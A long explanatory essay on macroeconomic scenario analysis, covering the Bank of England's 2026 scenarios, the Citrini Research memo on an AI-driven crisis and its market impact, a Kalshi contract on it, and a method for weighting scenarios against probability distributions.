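The Financial Times raised a more technical problem, which Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions* recounts. The newspaper took the Bank's August 2025 estimates of how much a given rise in oil prices changes inflation and output, and applied them to the energy prices in the April scenarios. This gave much higher inflation in Scenario B than the Bank had published, and much lower output in both B and C. One of the Bank's two models implied a moderate recession by mid-2027.

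The published growth figures look surprisingly similar. In the year to mid-2027, the economy grows by 0.8% in scenarios A and B and by 0.5% in C, even though gas peaks at almost twice the price in C. Growth is similar in A and B because extra saving in A weakens demand and offsets the benefit of cheaper energy.

Growth may differ little between B and C partly because both assume the same interest-rate path, so the Bank does not react to their very different rates of inflation. In mid-2027 the market rate is about 4.2% in both, which after subtracting inflation is a real rate of about 1.0% in B and −1.4% in C. Borrowing is therefore much cheaper in real terms in C, which supports spending. In the version of C where the Bank raises rates to 5.25%, output is weaker.

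This does not settle the matter, because the earlier estimates and the April scenarios still seem to imply different effects from an oil shock. The error may be in the earlier estimates, which Traders Union describes as three to four times larger than those of other major central banks. The April report did not explain the difference. An explanation was especially important because there was no central projection to compare with earlier ones, so outsiders had few other ways to check how the Bank's view of the economy had changed.

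### The return of a central projection

The Bank of England used the April scenarios for one quarter. Energy prices fell in June after a memorandum of understanding between the United States and Iran. Taylor reported that an updated Scenario B was now close to an updated Scenario A, and that the Bank expected inflation to peak at 3¼%. The agreement broke down in July and prices rose again, but the July edition of the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) restored the central projection. It describes the projection as a baseline that a majority of the committee agreed was reasonable, a lower standard than a shared best guess.

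Two scenarios, now with descriptive names, accompanied the central projection. The "milder" scenario had slightly cheaper energy, more saving and no second-round effects. In the "adverse" scenario, oil cost about 30% more than in the central projection and gas about 60% more, with stronger second-round effects. Inflation peaked at 3.0% in the milder scenario, 3.2% in the central projection and 4.5% in the adverse scenario.

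The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has the same format, with a central projection and two scenarios called "weaker demand" and "adverse inflation". The table compares the three sets:

| Projected inflation (%) | Lower branch | Middle branch | Higher branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, one year ahead | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| April, two years ahead | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
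| July, one year ahead | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| July, two years ahead | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| November, one year ahead | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| November, two years ahead | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In July and November the middle path is the central projection, so readers who assume it is the main one are now right. The November set also partly fixes the problem Taylor identified. Its weaker demand scenario uses the same energy prices as the central projection, so the two differ only in demand and its effect on wages and prices. In the adverse inflation scenario, however, energy prices and second-round effects still change together.

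Both reports have fan charts around the central projection, despite Bernanke's advice to drop them. The Bank now bases the charts' width only on past forecast errors outside the pandemic. It no longer tilts the charts to show which way the risks lean, so readers have to get that information from the text and the scenarios. In July the adverse scenario was 1.5 points above the central projection one year ahead and the milder one only 0.2 points below, which fitted the committee's view that high inflation was the greater risk.

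The July scenarios went out of date quickly. Oil rose from an average of $78 a barrel before the July report to $108 before the November one, and in November the Bank raised its interest rate to 4%. It now expected inflation to reach about 5% in mid-2027, above the peak in July's adverse scenario. In July the Bank had warned that outcomes as bad as April's Scenario C were still possible, though less likely than the adverse scenario. Readers who had kept Scenario C in mind, with its 5.6% inflation in mid-2027, would have been better prepared for the new projection than those who looked only at the July scenarios.

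The return of a central number also made it easy to write headlines that treat a projection as a fact. The Resolution Foundation, a British research group, titled a press release *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*, and the title goes on to say that the Bank "delivers a £670 blow to pay packets". The £670 is the effect of the higher inflation projection on the average private-sector salary in 2027. It depends on energy prices following the futures market, which they had not done since July, and on interest rates rising to about 4.9% by the end of that year.

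## The February 2026 memo on an economic crisis caused by AI

Private analysts also publish scenarios, but they have no committee to decide how much narrative or how many caveats to include. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on the newsletter platform Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. James van Geelen, who runs the firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

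The essay takes the form of a memo from 30 June 2028 that looks back on two years of crisis. In the memo, unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, the main index of American share prices, is 38% below its peak of October 2026. That unemployment rate is about as high as in the Federal Reserve's harshest stress tests. The essay's second paragraph begins, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." By Monday evening, news outlets were naming the essay as one cause of an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index.

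### From AI agents to mortgages

The story starts with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies use them to write their own software, or threaten to, so software suppliers have to cut prices. The suppliers lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Other companies do the same. Many suppliers charge per user, so they also lose revenue when their customers lay off staff. Shopping agents find the cheapest seller and avoid card fees of 2–3%, which hurts delivery apps, travel sites and payment companies.

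Laid-off office workers take worse jobs. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber and earning $45,000. These workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and replace more of their staff with AI. Van Geelen and Shah call this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". The economy is in recession by spring 2027. Software companies then default on their loans, life insurers whose money financed those loans take losses, and share prices crash in November. By mid-2028, investors worry about the mortgages of well-paid people with excellent credit.

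The memo mixes real facts with invented ones at nearly every step:

| Link | Real | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI tools that write programs quickly | A large customer that wins a 30% discount in summer 2026 |
| Spending | The top tenth of earners account for about half of consumer spending | A 2% fall in white-collar jobs that cuts discretionary spending by 3–4% |
| Loans | A $5 billion loan to the software company Zendesk | Zendesk's default in 2027 |
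| Insurers | The investment firm Apollo's purchase of the life insurer Athene | A warning about Athene's credit rating, after which Apollo's shares fall 22% |
| Housing | A $13 trillion mortgage market | An 11% fall in San Francisco house prices |

### The past tense and the missing baseline

A conventional scenario might say that unemployment would reach about 10% by mid-2028 if AI replaced many office workers and Congress failed to respond. The memo uses the past tense and omits the condition, so the rate "printed 10.2% this morning". When a sentence such as "By Q2 2027, the economy was in recession" is quoted alone, it reads as a fact or a very confident prediction.

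The exact dates and decimals add to this effect, as do the headlines that van Geelen and Shah invented and credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. They also made up statements by Kevin Warsh as Fed chair, a job he did not yet have. Someone who skimmed the essay, or saw a screenshot of one headline, could easily have been confused. The detail may have made the crisis seem more plausible even to an attentive reader, as detail did for the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's 1982 experiment.

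The opening disclaimer is clear but brief, and a joke follows it: "This isn't bear porn or AI doomer fan-fiction." The essay gives no probability, and its only hint about likelihood is the phrase "left tail risks", investors' jargon for unlikely but very bad outcomes. It also describes only one course of events, so readers cannot see what van Geelen and Shah thought would happen if AI spread more slowly or the government acted sooner.

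The memo's headline figure, a 38% fall in share prices, is hard to interpret without a baseline. The fall starts from a peak that had not happened yet, with the S&P 500 near 8,000. That fall would take the index to about 4,960, which is 28% below its level just before the memo came out. The HM Treasury scenarios of 2016 had a similar problem, because their falls in house prices were measured against a rising baseline.

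In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the memo with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He recalls that the play was presented as live news and that thousands of people panicked, even though the broadcast occasionally told listeners it was a drama. Historians have questioned how many people panicked, and there is similar doubt about how much the memo moved share prices.

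The story form let van Geelen and Shah show how trouble in one industry might spread to another, and it probably drew far more readers than a drier version would have.

### The share-price falls of 23 February

On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.04%, the Dow 1.66% and software shares 3.82%. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, attributed the panic to a "real" source, tariffs, and a "fictitious" one, the memo, which he blamed for much of the fall in software shares. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

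There was plenty of other news. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and on Saturday he announced new ones of 15%. Several of the companies with the largest falls also had specific troubles:

| Company | Fall on 23 February | News that day or shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | The AI company Anthropic said its tools could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that earns IBM a lot of money |
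| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic had a new tool that finds security flaws in software |
| KKR | 8.9% | Blue Owl, another investment firm, was restricting withdrawals |
| American Express | 7.2% | The memo |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights |

The figures for IBM and KKR come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, and the figure for American Express comes from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). The others come from the Associated Press's closing report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), which attributes the day's falls to tariffs and fear of AI and doesn't mention the memo.

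The timing also counts against a large effect. The memo had been public since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and rose briefly, as *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) noted around midday. Fear of AI had been hurting share prices for weeks. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, the index fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026). It fell less on 23 February. *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026) said on 17 February that such fears were already "dominating markets".

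The best evidence that the memo moved share prices comes from the companies that van Geelen and Shah named. American Express, Blackstone and Capital One were among the day's biggest losers in finance, and DoorDash, Uber and Salesforce also fell, according to The Edge Singapore. TheStreet Pro reported that Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, had spread the essay on social media. The memo therefore probably explains a good part of the fall in payment companies, but perhaps only a small part of the fall in the whole index. Edwards quotes the Financial Times as saying that blog posts could now move share prices, or at least that people think they do.

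Even if the memo had been the only news, the fall would not show that investors mistook it for a forecast. A scenario can draw attention to a neglected risk. If investors raised their estimate of the probability of a 28% fall in share prices by just under 4 percentage points, that would justify a 1.04% fall (1.04 ÷ 28). They could have sold for that reason while understanding that the crisis was hypothetical.

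### How the press described it

Most of the longer articles kept the memo's label. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called the memo "financial fiction", and *Meet Alap Shah* (Das, 2026) had "scenario, not prediction" in its headline.

Short market summaries were less careful. *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) said that Citrini Research had "indicated AI advancements could lead to 10% unemployment", as if this were a research finding. CNBC's market report, reposted by juliachencoding (2026) in *Feb 23 2026*, used the phrase "would lead to 10% unemployment". Trading Economics wrote of "research warning of massive AI-driven unemployment". By June, Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), an analysis for people betting on events, said that Citrini "projects" a crisis by 2028.

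Van Geelen's firm kept describing the essay as hypothetical. In April, Citrini (2026) joked in the introduction to a report on the Strait of Hormuz that the firm occasionally wrote "hypothetical scenarios that result in us receiving death threats".

### Which links follow from a model

Van Geelen and Shah describe their aim as "modeling a scenario", but they use no equations and do not show how they arrived at 10.2% or 38%. Readers can still check some of the steps against other figures in the memo.

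For example, van Geelen and Shah write that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cut discretionary spending by 3–4%, and that white-collar workers account for about 75% of such spending. If 2% of those workers stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. To reach 3–4%, the job losses would have to fall mainly on the highest earners, or people who still had jobs would have to cut back out of fear. Van Geelen and Shah assume that both happen.

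Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight on 24 February. He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Survey data showed little growth in the share of people who used AI at work every day, and job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. These data were reasonable evidence that no crisis had begun, but weak evidence about 2028, because most of the job losses in the memo come later and AI was improving quickly.

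Flight's second argument is that the cost of computing power would act as the brake that van Geelen and Shah said was missing. Replacing most office work would take far more computing power than companies use now. Rising demand would make that power more expensive, and companies would keep workers for tasks where it cost more than they did. The memo instead assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper. Which is right depends on how fast suppliers can build data centres and improve the technology, and neither side estimated this. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, published in April, Flight (2026) took recent market movements as a sign that investors had underestimated how much computing power AI needs.

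He also objected on accounting grounds. Total output equals total spending, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This is a fair criticism of the memo's phrase "Ghost GDP", meaning output that never circulates through the economy, because all output is income for someone. But it does not rule out the recession, because in the memo output grows in 2026, while companies invest heavily in AI, and then falls in 2027.

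The main disagreement is over who spends the money that companies save on wages. In the memo's example, a company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Workers lose $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, and the other $15 million becomes extra profit or lower prices.

Suppose it all becomes profit. Suppose also that the workers would have spent 90% of their lost pay, or $27 million, and that AI suppliers spend all of their extra revenue on chips, power and staff. Then:

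fall in total spending = 27 − 15 − (share of extra profit that owners spend or invest × 15)

Total spending falls by $7.5 million if owners spend or invest 30% of the extra profit, and does not fall if they spend or invest 80%. Spending within the United States would fall further if much of the money went to chipmakers in Taiwan, which prospers in the memo. Flight pointed out that owners do spend some of their income, though a smaller share than workers, and that governments can tax and redistribute profits, but he did not put a number on any of this either.

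Flight concluded that a lasting slump would require faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no response from government, very little new investment and unlimited computing power. The crisis in the memo would not require all of that. Unemployment was 4.28% when Flight wrote, so it would have to rise by about 6 points to reach the memo's level, which would be a severe recession but far short of the replacement of all labour. His point about government is stronger, because Congress approved large payments to households within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns in 2020, whereas politicians in the memo are only starting to consider proposals after a year of recession.

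Flight's rebuttal does not cover the loans, insurers and mortgages. This gap matters because a credit crisis could turn moderate job losses into a deep recession. The Fed's main model had the same gap in December 2007.

### A price on the story

On 25 February, Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, opened a contract called "Will the Citrini scenario happen?" It pays $1 if at least three of five conditions appear in data released before July 2028. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* gives the rules:

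| Condition | Equivalent in the memo |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | 10.2% on 30 June 2028, the last day that counts |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the contract opened | About 4,960, when the threshold is probably around 4,800 |
| House prices down more than 10% in a year in any of six cities | Down 11% in San Francisco |
| Workers' share of national income below 50% | Profits soar while real wages fall |
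| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | A "deflationary spiral" threatens |

Unlike the memo, the contract is precise enough that anyone can check whether it should pay out. If it costs 30 cents, traders seem to think it has about a 30% chance of paying out. Kalshi reported in March that the price had risen from about 10 cents to over 30, and described the price as the chance of the "Citrini scenario" happening.

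But none of the conditions involves AI. The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have met at least three of them, because share prices fell by more than half, house prices in Phoenix plunged, and consumer prices were lower in mid-2009 than a year earlier. The price tripled in the same weeks that war broke out in the Middle East and energy prices jumped, so traders may have been reacting partly to the war.

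Suppose the 30% consists of an 18% chance that something else causes a crisis and a 12% chance that AI does. If a quarter of the AI crises also spread through software loans, insurers and mortgages, the memo's full story has a probability of only 3%. The contract can also understate the chance of a crisis like the memo's. It would pay nothing if an identical crisis arrived six months late, and the fall in share prices in the memo might narrowly fail to count.

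The price is also a rough measure of what traders believe. On 14 June 2026 the last trade was at 29 cents, while buyers were offering 30 and sellers were asking 31, according to Octagon AI. Trading over the previous day totalled only $876, so one modest order could have moved the price. Like option prices, it may also have included a premium for insurance. The prices of other Kalshi contracts at the time reflected considerable worry about jobs. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reports odds of 47% that unemployment would exceed 9% before 2030, whatever the cause.

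One of the memo's dated details came fairly close. It has the S&P 500 near 8,000 in October 2026, and on 13 October traders put the odds of the index passing that level during the year at 72%. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that a sell-off in AI-related shares had cut those odds to 6% by 20 November. Earlier that month, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) reported that traders saw almost no chance of a recession in 2026, but the memo's recession does not begin until 2027. The index was then at 7,385, so it would have to fall by about 35% to meet the contract's condition.

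## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Van Geelen and Shah gave their crisis no probability, and Kalshi's traders then put a price on a more loosely defined event that could happen without AI. Central banks usually omit probabilities too. The ECB's staff, the Bank of Canada in 2025 and the Bank of England in April 2026 published scenarios without them. Private firms such as Oxford Economics and Moody's Analytics often attach probabilities because their clients want a single figure that accounts for risk, as Adrian and colleagues note.

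### Why a reader wants a number

Someone deciding whether to prepare for a scenario needs to know how likely it is. Suppose a government can spend 0.1% of GDP on gas storage that would save 1% of GDP if the severe scenario happened. On average, the storage saves more than it costs only if the scenario's probability is above 10%. If the scenario comes with an estimate of the loss but no probability, the government can't tell whether the storage is worth buying.

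Readers who aren't given a probability tend to supply their own. In the Bank of England's chart experiment, more than three-quarters of the public named a specific probability for charts that contained none. Officials also describe likelihood in words. In July 2026 Lagarde said that the milder scenario from June had become unlikely, according to Newsquawk, which treats such remarks as a "soft revision to the outlook". But "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and since ECB staff gave no figure in June, nobody outside the ECB could tell how far its view had moved.

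Readers can also check probabilities against outcomes, which was Aikman's argument for fan charts. If, over the years, a central bank gives each of 50 clearly defined events a 10% chance, about five should happen.

### Why an institution may refuse

Rolf Strauch, chief economist of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, defended the usual practice in an interview with Confrontations Europe (2026). His team's adverse scenario combined two large shocks, which pushed the euro area towards recession and raised inflation to as much as 5%, with policy unchanged. He said his team was examining "what happens if things go wrong" and did not want to predict how governments and the central bank would react. A probability for this scenario would be the chance that both shocks hit and neither governments nor the central bank respond. That chance is probably close to zero, and it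 would be a poor guide to how much anyone should worry about the shocks.

Many scenarios also have too few precedents for anyone to calculate a probability. War closing the Strait of Hormuz is one example, and economists also disagree about how the economy would respond to a closure. Adrian and colleagues call this "deep uncertainty", meaning that decision-makers cannot agree on a model or on the probabilities to put into it. A published probability of 15% would look like a measurement even though it was somebody's judgment.

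The author would also have to decide what the probability refers to. A single path has no probability, so the author would have to choose a range, such as inflation above 5% in 2027. But, as with the Kalshi contract, inflation could exceed 5% for reasons unrelated to the scenario's story. The author could instead define the range by the cause, such as oil above $130 for a year, but then the probability would not cover the inflation that is supposed to follow. Either way, many readers would take the number as the probability of the line on the chart.

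Bank supervisors can convey how harsh a scenario is, without giving its probability, by comparing it with past recessions. The ECB has done this for its stress-test scenarios, adapting a method first proposed for the Federal Reserve's. In one version, which accounts for initial financial conditions, the 2025 scenario is the most severe. The comparison helps readers judge a scenario's severity but not its probability, since a scenario worse than any past recession could have a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand.

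These objections are strongest against assigning a probability to a whole story. They are much weaker against assigning one to a defined outcome, such as inflation above 5%, because surveys and option prices already give rough probabilities for such outcomes. Scenario synthesis, a statistical method, starts from the probabilities of outcomes and uses them to weight scenarios.

### From the New York Fed's judgment to a formula

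Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were already weighting their scenarios by judgment in the 2000s. They had information that most forecasters lacked, because the bank trades in financial markets for the Fed and supervises some of the largest banks. In August 2007 its president, Timothy Geithner, warned the FOMC that the turmoil in credit markets could do substantial damage, and that the committee would act too late if it waited for clear evidence of weaker demand.

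*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-picked weights with a calculation. The same four researchers refined the calculation in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026).

They begin by turning each branch into a distribution. Most published branches are single lines, so the spread around them usually comes from the baseline. The credit-crunch scenario of December 2007 had growth of −0.4%. In 2025 the researchers made that figure the median by changing how much of the baseline's probability was above and below it, without altering the shape on either side. This gave the "credit crunch" a 15% chance of growth above 2.0%, although growth in the baseline was only 1.3%. In 2026 they moved the whole baseline distribution down instead, which gives a 15% chance of growth above about 0.8%. That is more sensible, but it still assumes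 that forecasters would be as certain in a financial crisis as in an ordinary year. Adrian and colleagues would prefer staff to produce a full distribution for each scenario, using a model suited to it.

Next they choose a reference distribution, which is somebody's view of all possible outcomes and is not tied to any scenario. It can come from a survey, a statistical model or the judgment of a central bank's staff.

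They then look for the weights that bring the weighted combination of branches, or mixture, as close as possible to the reference. To measure closeness, they imagine a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin, draws an outcome from either the mixture or the reference, and shows you only the outcome. The measure is the probability that you would, on average, give to the wrong source. It is 0.5 if the two distributions are identical, and falls towards zero as they separate:

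closeness = Σ (mixture × reference) ÷ (mixture + reference)

The sum runs over every range of outcomes, or becomes an integral if the outcomes are continuous.

Last, they measure what even the best mixture fails to cover. The share covered is:

share covered = 1 ÷ Σ (mixture² ÷ reference)

This is the "effective sample size", which statisticians use to check how well draws from one distribution can stand in for draws from another.

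### Three branches and a survey

Take the three branches from the example near the start, in which energy prices settle, stay high, or jump again with wages following. The analyst there assigned the probabilities directly. Here the weights come from an invented survey:

| Inflation next year | Prices settle | Prices stay high | Prices jump again | Survey | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
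| Below 3% | 90% | 20% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| 3% to 5% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| 5% to 7% | 0% | 10% | 70% | 18% | 20% |
| Above 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| **Weight** | **0.50** | **0.25** | **0.25** | | |

With these weights, the mixture's probability of inflation below 3% is (0.50 × 90) + (0.25 × 20) + (0.25 × 0) = 50%. Closeness is 0.474 out of a possible 0.5, and no other weights do better. The share covered is 90%. The missing 10% is the survey's probability of inflation above 7%, which no branch reaches, so the analyst knows to put another scenario there.

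If the analyst drops the third branch, the best weights become 0.46 for prices that settle and 0.54 for prices that stay high, and coverage falls to 78%. The weight on "stay high" more than doubles, even though nobody's view of energy prices has changed, because that branch is now the only one in which inflation can exceed 5%.

For this reason, Adrian and colleagues warn that the weights are "not generally interpretable" as probabilities that the scenarios will occur. The weights are the ordinary probabilities of the scenarios' conditions only when the set is built with one model and has no gaps or overlaps.

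The researchers add a small penalty that keeps every published weight above zero, so that two nearly identical scenarios share the weight and a tiny change in the data does not shift all of it from one to the other. They also cap each alternative's weight at the baseline's, because the baseline is the central projection.

### The Federal Reserve's set of December 2007

The Board's seven domestic alternatives were mostly mild. In 2026, Adrian and colleagues weighted them using two probability distributions for 2008 growth from the time, one from the New York Fed's staff and one from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. They estimated the staff's probabilities from a printed bar chart, using Anthropic's Claude to read the bar heights. The staff's distribution implies a 25% chance that output would fall over the four quarters of 2008, compared with 7% for the survey's.

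The 2025 paper used a third reference, a statistical model that predicts growth partly from financial conditions. It also added a "backstop", an artificial branch with its median in the middle of the set and tails as wide as the widest of the others. The backstop has no story behind it, so a large weight on it is a warning that the real scenarios are missing something.

| Branch | New York Fed staff | Survey of forecasters | Statistical model, with backstop |
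|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Credit crunch | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Stronger demand with better exports | left out | left out | 0.27 |
| More room to grow | 0.24 | 0.31 | left out |
| Greater cost pressures | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Interest rates as futures markets expected | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
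| Backstop | – | – | 0.27 |
| **Share not covered** | **31%** | **26%** | **29%** |

For the same month, the credit crunch scenario has a weight of 0.24 when the reference is the New York Fed's figures and 0.01 when it is the survey's. A policymaker would have taken the scenario seriously with the first reference but could have ignored it with the second.

The ties in the table come from the cap, which prevents any alternative from getting more weight than the baseline. With the New York Fed's distribution, three alternatives reach the cap, so they and the baseline each get a weight of 0.24. With the survey, the cap makes the fit worse. "More room to grow" alone covers 83% of the survey's distribution, but the whole weighted set covers only about 74%.

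The housing correction scenario has almost no weight in any column, although housing was at the centre of the crisis. Its growth figure was so close to the baseline's that including it did not help the mixture cover the bad outcomes.

Even the most favourable weights could not make up for the missing severe scenario. Calculated from the published parameters, the probability of growth below −2% was about one in ten in the New York Fed's distribution and about one in fifty in the best mixture. Output then fell by more than 2%. The same briefing also included a separate set of international simulations, one of them with a downside for the United States. The researchers acknowledge that leaving these out makes the briefing's scenarios appear to understate the risks somewhat more than they did.

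The survey fits the scenarios better than the New York Fed's distribution does, but only because the survey gave so little probability to bad outcomes. In the month the recession began, staff who relied on the survey would have concluded that their set lacked a more optimistic scenario rather than a more pessimistic one.

### A calmer year

By December 2018 the Federal Reserve Board's staff were using several models, and the one they used for the recession scenario had a proper financial sector. Both the New York Fed and the Board also had statistical models of the risks to growth. The last column of the table weights the scenarios using growth and core inflation together.

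| Branch | Growth in 2019 (%) | New York Fed's model | Board's model | New York Fed's model, with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Financial-based recession | −0.7 | 0.07 | less than 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Stronger supply side | 3.1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Supply constraints | 2.4 | left out | left out | 0.01 |
| Greater sensitivity to interest rates | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
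| Foreign slowdown | 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| **Share not covered** | | **4%** | **11%** | **20%** |

On growth alone, the set of scenarios covered the risks far better than in 2007, partly because both models gave a slump a low probability, which left less risk to cover.

The Board's model describes how far growth might differ from the staff's own forecast, so the reference is centred close to the baseline by construction. That makes the baseline's weight of 0.87 less impressive. Under the New York Fed's model, which is a more independent check, the baseline's weight is a little under half.

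Adding inflation changes the order of the alternatives. The weight on the foreign slowdown rises from 0.17 to 0.38, because that scenario combines weak growth with low inflation, and the reference leaned towards low inflation. The scenario with greater sensitivity to interest rates has nearly the same growth, so growth alone could barely separate the two. But its inflation is 2.0%, as in the baseline, and its weight falls from 0.13 to 0.03. Using two variables separates the scenarios better, though it also makes it harder for the set to cover all the possibilities, and the uncovered share rises from 4% to 20%.

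### Scenarios A, B and C

In July 2026 Bank of England staff applied the method to the three scenarios from April. There was no central projection, so they removed the cap. Their main reference was the Decision Maker Panel, a survey that asks British firms to give probabilities for inflation a year ahead. Firms are a reasonable choice because they set the prices and wages through which second-round effects would come.

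Scenario B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, C a third and A almost none. Staff then repeated the exercise without C, and did the same for interest rates, using the distribution that option prices implied:

| Share of the reference covered | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, each part of the distribution | 87–89% | 99% |
| Interest rate, lower side | 84% | – |
| Interest rate, middle half | 74% | 94% |
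| Interest rate, upper side | 41% | 94% |

For inflation, dropping scenario C loses about a tenth of the risks that firms saw. For interest rates, it loses more than half of the upper side, because the staff model's rates for A and B are similar and well below those for C. C's weight here was two-fifths, so the mixture has two humps, which a single central path would represent badly.

The 99% applies only to outcomes between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the firms' distribution. A set of scenarios could score 99% and still miss the top tenth, where the failures of 2007 and 2022 were. Coverage also gets worse further ahead. Adrian and colleagues report that at three years the mixture captures about 87% of the inflation risk in the survey.

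Scenario C's weight of a third is probably not firms' estimate of its probability, since Taylor placed it far out in the tail. More likely, firms thought high inflation was quite possible, for whatever reason, and C was the only scenario that included it. If staff had added Taylor's Scenario M, with a more persistent energy shock and strong second-round effects, it would probably have taken some of C's weight.

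The weights still contained useful information. If each distribution is centred on its published path, the weighted average for inflation in mid-2027 is about (⅔ × 3.2) + (⅓ × 5.6) = 4.0%, well above the 3.2% in Scenario B and closer to the nearly 5% that the Bank expected by November. But one episode is not much evidence, and firms could hardly have foreseen in April the reasons energy prices rose after July.

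### What the weights cannot settle

The 2007 results support the objection that the weights are only as good as the reference. No statistic in the exercise would have given a policymaker in December 2007 reason to trust the New York Fed's staff over the professional forecasters, and the better fit wrongly favored the forecasters.

The New York Fed's distribution also came from weighting scenarios by judgment. When Adrian and colleagues use it as the reference, their calculation applies that judgment to the Board's scenarios. The calculation usefully makes the judgment explicit and easy to repeat, but does not replace it.

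They propose reporting the weights under every plausible reference and treating the spread as a measure of doubt. This is honest, but it may not help much with a decision. For the credit crunch, the weights run from 0.01 to 0.24. Even if those figures were probabilities, the government's 10% threshold for gas storage would fall in the middle of the range. They also argue that a low weight on a scenario about a neglected danger may reveal a fault in the reference rather than in the scenario. That is true, but someone has to suspect the fault already to read the weight that way.

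The weights are even less informative about causes. In 2007, "more room to grow" and "stronger demand with better exports" had the same growth, 1.9%, so the method could not give them separate weights and the researchers had to leave one out. They kept the exports scenario in the 2025 paper, where it received a weight of 0.27, and the other in the 2026 paper, where it received 0.24 or 0.31. A reader of the first paper might conclude that exports were an important upside risk, and a reader of the second that the economy's capacity was growing faster than expected. These explanations call for different policies, because extra demand tends to raise inflation and extra capacity to lower it. Adding inflation to the exercise would help to separate the two scenarios, but there will always be others that have different causes and the same numbers.

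Central banks have nevertheless begun to use the method. At the ECB, Zimic's *Looking beyond the baseline* (2026) presents it as an aid to assessing risks. A Banque de France blog post goes further and combines scenarios into a single path for interest rates, using weights meant to reflect each scenario's "economic plausibility". According to Adrian and colleagues, the post's reference was the ECB's survey of forecasters. They caution against describing the weights as plausibility or likelihood. They also point out that the best path for interest rates is not simply the weighted average of the best paths for each scenario, since policymakers learn as events unfold and their decisions change the outcomes.

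The Bank of England's staff say the weights do not show what policy should be, and they expect the method to be most useful for choosing and calibrating scenarios. The evidence so far fits that narrower use. With a reference that gave enough weight to financial stress, the calculation would have shown the Board's staff in December 2007 that their set of scenarios was too mild, and roughly how much worse the missing scenario needed to be.

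## Writing up a set of scenarios, and judging it afterwards

Many misreadings of scenarios begin with a headline, a label or a missing condition, which an author can fix without changing any numbers. In the analyst's example from the opening section, energy prices settle next year (45% chance, 2.0% inflation), stay high (35% chance, 3.5% inflation), or jump again with wages following (20% chance, 6.0% inflation). A fictional central bank could publish these figures in two different ways.

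### A version that invites misreading

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Headline | Inflation to hit 3.5% next year, or 6% in severe case |
| First sentence | Inflation will be 3.5% next year in the central scenario, within a range of 2.0% to 6.0%. |
| Chart title | Inflation outlook |
| Chart lines | "Mild" (thin), "Central" (thick), "Severe" (thin) |
| Footnote | These scenarios are illustrative and are not forecasts. Annex B lists the assumptions. |

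| Scenario | Inflation next year |
|---|---|
| Mild | 2.0% |
| Central | 3.5% |
| Severe | 6.0% |

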